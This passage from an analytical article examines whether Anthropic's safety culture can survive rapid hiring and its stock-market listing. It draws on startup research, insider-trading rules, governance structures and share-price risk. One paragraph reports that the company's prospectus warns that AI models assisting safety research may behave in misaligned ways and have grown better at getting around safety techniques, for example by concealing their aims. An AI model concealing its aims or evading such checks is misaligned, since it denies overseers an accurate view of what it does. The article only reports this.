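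According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, and that Anthropic had then deliberately slowed hiring to protect quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. The slowdown didn't last, and the staff more than doubled in 2025. 凤凰网's August 2026 article says executives had told outsiders that they didn't plan a large expansion, because they didn't want to lay people off later as Claude took over more of the work. By then the staff probably numbered well over 4,000.

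Claude may also change how newcomers learn. 凤凰网 reports that employees rely heavily on it when making decisions, so a new engineer may ask Claude a question that a colleague would once have answered. Claude can give thousands of people a consistent account of what the company believes, but newcomers will still learn more from what they see managers reward.

### What insiders told Fortune

Five insiders told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its workforce has changed. Many early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Some people now question whether a culture that began with those early employees can survive at a public company.

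Daniela Amodei had given the opposite impression at the Nasdaq a few hours before trading began. "Anthropic is an unusual company. Some might say weird," she joked, and stressed its "safety-first" culture. In its answer to Nolan, the company described its vision as AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center". That answer describes what Anthropic makes, not whether a typical employee hired in 2026 worries about the same things as one hired in 2021.

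Five former employees' accounts can't show what more than 5,000 people think, and "at times" suggests that the company sometimes regained control. But former employees who saw Anthropic at two sizes can compare them, which most current staff can't do. Their account is also plausible, because it would be surprising if so much hiring had changed nothing.

A staff with fewer effective altruists isn't necessarily less careful. An engineer who spent ten years on aircraft software may be better at spotting a dangerous shortcut than an effective altruist. 凤凰网 reports that some people joined expecting a company of effective altruists and were surprised to find ambitious researchers building new models. They may have misjudged Anthropic from the start, in which case their surprise is weak evidence that the company has changed.

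Anthropic could find out more by asking every employee the same questions about safety three months after they join and again after a year. If people hired in 2026 start further from the founders' views than earlier recruits did, the hiring has changed. If they then match earlier recruits by the end of the year, the company is still teaching its culture successfully.

### Companies that hire for commitment

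Research on young companies is somewhat encouraging for Amodei, at least about the years before an IPO. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, began following 167 young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. The researchers sorted the firms by their founders' ideas about what attaches people to a company, how to control their work and whom to hire. *Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists the five models they found.

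| Model | Share of firms | What attracts or holds employees | Control | Main basis for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 31% | Challenging work | Informal, by peers | Specific skills |
| Star | 8% | Professional commitment to excellence | Little | Long-term potential |
| Commitment | 7% | Strong emotional bonds | Informal, by peers | Cultural fit |
| Bureaucracy | 5% | Challenging work | Formal procedures | Specific skills |
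| Autocracy | 3% | Money | Close personal oversight | Specific skills |

The other 46% mixed features of several models. The commitment firms were the most likely to reach an IPO, which surprised people who expected technical talent to matter most.

The psychologist Adam Grant, who retells the study in *Originals* (2016), reports that after commitment firms listed, their market value grew more slowly than that of star or engineering firms. He attributes this to such companies attracting and keeping people who resemble one another, and then finding it hard to change.

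These results call for some caution. The comparison after the IPO rests on very few companies, since seven per cent of 167 is about 12 firms and not all of them went public. The firms were also far smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic fits the commitment model only partly. It screens for shared values, but it also looks for exceptional talent, as a star firm would, and pays extremely well.

In *Labor Pains* (2001), part of the same project, Baron, Hannan and Burton found that firms whose leaders switched from one model to another lost more employees, mostly those who had been there longest. They attributed this to disenchantment among long-serving employees. If Anthropic's early employees come to feel that money or formal rules have replaced the mission, the people best able to teach newcomers may be the first to leave.

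### Trust in managers after a listing

When Goldman Sachs, a bank that helped to sell Anthropic's shares, went public in 1999, the first page of its prospectus listed its business principles, including "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." The economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales use this example in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014). They found that 85% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section about their culture on their websites. Innovation was the most common value, at 80%.

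Advertising values seems to achieve little. In *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), an early draft of their research, the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found no correlation between the values companies advertised and those held by their employees, or even by their managers. Their 2013 paper, *The Value of Corporate Culture*, compared firms' performance with employees' answers to surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute. Proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to performance, but firms did better when employees saw their top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

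That second finding is close to Amodei's theory, since he wants his staff to believe that the leaders mean what they say. But the economist Peter Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* that the data give only a snapshot of each firm, so they can't show whether a strong culture causes good performance or the other way round. For example, employees may well trust their bosses more because they have just become rich.

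The same research found that publicly traded firms were less able to sustain integrity than private ones, which gives Anthropic a reason to worry about its listing. One possible reason for the difference, according to Chicago Booth, is that investors seem to take a long time to notice the value of a good culture. When a company first appears on Fortune's list of the 100 best companies to work for, its share price rises slowly over the following years instead of jumping immediately. A chief executive who wants a high share price this year therefore has a reason to break a promise that is expensive to keep.

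Amodei is better protected than most from that pressure because investors can't vote the founders out, but Guiso and colleagues found that conventional measures of corporate governance made little difference. Listed companies also differ from private ones in size, age and many other ways, so the effect of the listing is hard to isolate. And no company in an ordinary survey would have doubled its staff in the seven months before its IPO. The research supports asking Anthropic's employees every year whether they trust its leaders, and tracking how their answers change.

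### Inventors who leave

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein, an economist then at Stanford, separated the effects of an IPO from the traits of companies that choose to have one. He compared American firms that completed an IPO with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Firms that withdraw might simply be worse, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing, because a falling market leads some firms to withdraw for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

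After an IPO, other inventors cited the firm's new patents about 40% less often. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The listed firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside. In *Innovator's Dilemma*, Bernstein (2017) later asked whether IPOs, which people usually count as a sign of success in an innovative economy, are good for innovation.

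This line of research has the strongest causal evidence of the three. A firm that loses experienced inventors and hires replacements dilutes its culture even if it doesn't grow. But the firms studied filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and patents are a poor measure of what Anthropic does. Anthropic's researchers also need enormous amounts of computing power, which the IPO helps pay for and which they would struggle to find at a small private company. Most Anthropic employees' shares are still locked up, so an exodus like the one Bernstein found would hardly have begun.

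### Frank talks and inside information

Since the IPO, some of what Amodei tells his staff is inside information, meaning unpublished news that a reasonable investor would consider important. A delay to the next Claude or the loss of a major customer would probably count. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

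The law allows Amodei to tell employees such things. Regulation FD, the American rule against giving some investors important news before others, makes an exception for people who have a duty to keep the news confidential. But employees who know the news mustn't trade on it or pass it to someone who might.

Listed companies usually deal with this by letting most employees trade only in the few weeks after each set of financial results. Amodei gives a talk every two weeks, so a five-week trading window would include two or three. If he mentioned in one of them that a new model had failed its safety tests, Anthropic would have to publish the news or stop everyone who heard it from trading. Such a remark could keep thousands of people from selling shares they had planned to sell, so the company's lawyers would have a good reason to ask him to leave it out.

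Anthropic considered the unusual step of requiring all employees to sell their shares through preset plans, according to a report by The Information relayed in July 2026 in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026). Under these plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the rule that allows them, people fix the amounts, dates and prices of their sales in advance, so what they learn later can't influence the sales. A person familiar with the discussions said the aim was to keep information flowing freely among employees after the listing. The company hadn't yet made a decision.

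Such plans are rare for ordinary staff. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and top executives to trade only through them, according to figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn cited by 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said more companies are considering the plans for a wider group of employees, especially start-ups with a lot of secret technology. Employees lose the freedom to choose when they sell, which would be a sacrifice at Anthropic, where the share price has moved by tens of dollars within days.

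People can set up these plans only when they don't hold inside information, and an ordinary employee must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale. If Amodei shares important secrets every fortnight, his staff will rarely be able to sign up legally. So even with these plans, Anthropic would need quiet periods or have to publish its important news quickly.

Amodei has never told employees everything. He said on a podcast in 2023 that he protects the few things that need it and is as open as possible about the rest. The protected things were then mainly technical. They now also include sales figures, release dates and large contracts, so there is less he can discuss freely. He can still talk about the company's purpose, politics, mistakes it has already admitted and his reasons for decisions it has announced, which covers much of what he says he uses the talks for.

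Shareholders who sue after the share price falls can demand internal messages as evidence. If Amodei wrote on Slack that a product was in trouble while the company told investors it was doing well, the message would be very damaging. The safest responses are to write nothing interesting or to tell employees and investors the same thing. He has mostly told them the same thing about the dangers of AI, and could try to do so about the business too.

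Google's history suggests that a company can keep talking frankly with its staff after a stock-market listing. It went public in 2004 and for years afterwards held a weekly meeting at which its leaders took questions from all staff. In 2019, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, made the meeting monthly and limited it mainly to products and strategy. Size and lost trust led to the change, 15 years after the listing. Google's parent company had more than 100,000 employees by then, employees had been leaking what was said at the meeting, and arguments over politics and military contracts had divided the staff.

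### How Anthropic described itself to investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows how frank the company is, even in a document lawyers have checked line by line. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that people "within our organization" share this concern, which most companies wouldn't want to disclose.

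Anthropic also disclosed a risk that misaligned behaviour by the models that help with its safety research could undermine that work. It warned that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims. However well Amodei hires people and explains his thinking, newcomers who leave their checking to Claude may share his worries but be unable to act on them, because they cannot tell what the models are doing.

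Mowshowitz was less impressed by the prospectus. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He believes Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the prospectus is far franker than other prospectuses but more cautious than Amodei's memos. It is weak evidence of whether the company is sincere, because warning investors about a risk makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true. Even a cynical management would have included many of these warnings.

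Employees can also learn about the company's priorities from the prospectus. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In September, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, partly because of the same process. He can reconcile the two by saying that everyone must slow down together. But a recruit who reads both has to decide which one describes the job, so the company will need to explain clearly how they fit together.

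### What the law protects

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more legal room to turn down profit. Its directors can delay a model for safety reasons and defend the decision by pointing to the company's stated purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, allows directors to put safety first but does little to require it. Informed, disinterested directors can generally choose any sensible balance between profit and the company's public purpose. Members of the public can't sue over that balance, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Many Anthropic employees could meet that requirement on their own, but they would probably lose unless the directors had ignored the public purpose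 altogether.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a stronger protection, because its trustees can generally choose most of the directors, so shareholders who want faster growth can't simply elect a new board. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust is good for corporate governance but not for AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic gives employees other than the co-founders a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, so dilution of the culture affects the company's legal defences as well as its habits. If the trustees wanted to slow down and the founders didn't, employees who care about the mission could refuse to help the founders overrule the trustees, but those who mainly wanted the share price to rise might be glad to help.

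Neither the corporate form nor the Trust can make an engineer report a worrying test result or make a manager listen. Directors know only what they are told, so if newcomers learn that raising problems is bad for their careers, even a well-intentioned board will approve releases based on incomplete reports.

### If the share price falls

Eric Ries, an entrepreneur and investor who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, thinks tension with shareholders could make running a public company extremely difficult for Amodei. Ries told The Information, in the profile that 凤凰网 translated, that Anthropic depends on expensive chips and data centres, so it has to keep investors happy enough to go on raising money. He asked what would happen once the share price fell.

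The founders can't settle this with their votes, because investors can still refuse to buy more shares. Fried reports that Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of computing costs, including minimum payments it owes however little capacity it uses. But many of its customers pay by usage and haven't committed to stay for years. Anthropic had a little over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the IPO and the private sale of stock alongside it brought the total to at most about $250 billion. That covers roughly two-fifths of the commitments, and the rest has to come from future profits, loans or new investors.

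If its share price falls, Anthropic has to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money. To raise $50 billion at $120 a share, it would have to sell about 417 million new shares, or 3% of the 13.4 billion that MarketWatch counts. At $60 it would have to sell twice as many. Existing owners would dislike that, but the company could survive it, and the cash it already holds gives it time to wait for a better price. The danger is greater if the price falls because revenue is falling, since Anthropic would then need more money just as investors became less willing to provide it.

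Investors had started asking for changes before the IPO. One fund manager who had met with the company told The Information that he wanted Amodei to stop frightening everyone, and others hoped he would talk less about existential risk. Another investor, before investing, had noted as an unusual risk that he didn't believe Amodei really cared about making money. A falling share price would give these investors more influence. It would also make each safety delay harder to defend, including to employees who had counted on the value of their shares.

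Some of those employees would probably leave. If the people who came mainly for the money went first, the remaining staff might care more about the mission, and the fall would undo some of the dilution of the culture. But the employees with the best offers elsewhere could also leave, including some experienced people who teach the culture. Amodei would have to explain bad news to thousands of worried people while his lawyers urged him to say less.

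He has faced this only briefly so far. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the IPO and lost another 8% on 25 November, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*. Five days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, which a chief executive mainly concerned with reassuring investors wouldn't have written. But by 3 December the price was far above the offer price again, and Anthropic hadn't needed to raise money in between. Ries was asking about a fall that lasts a year or more while the company still has to pay for computing.
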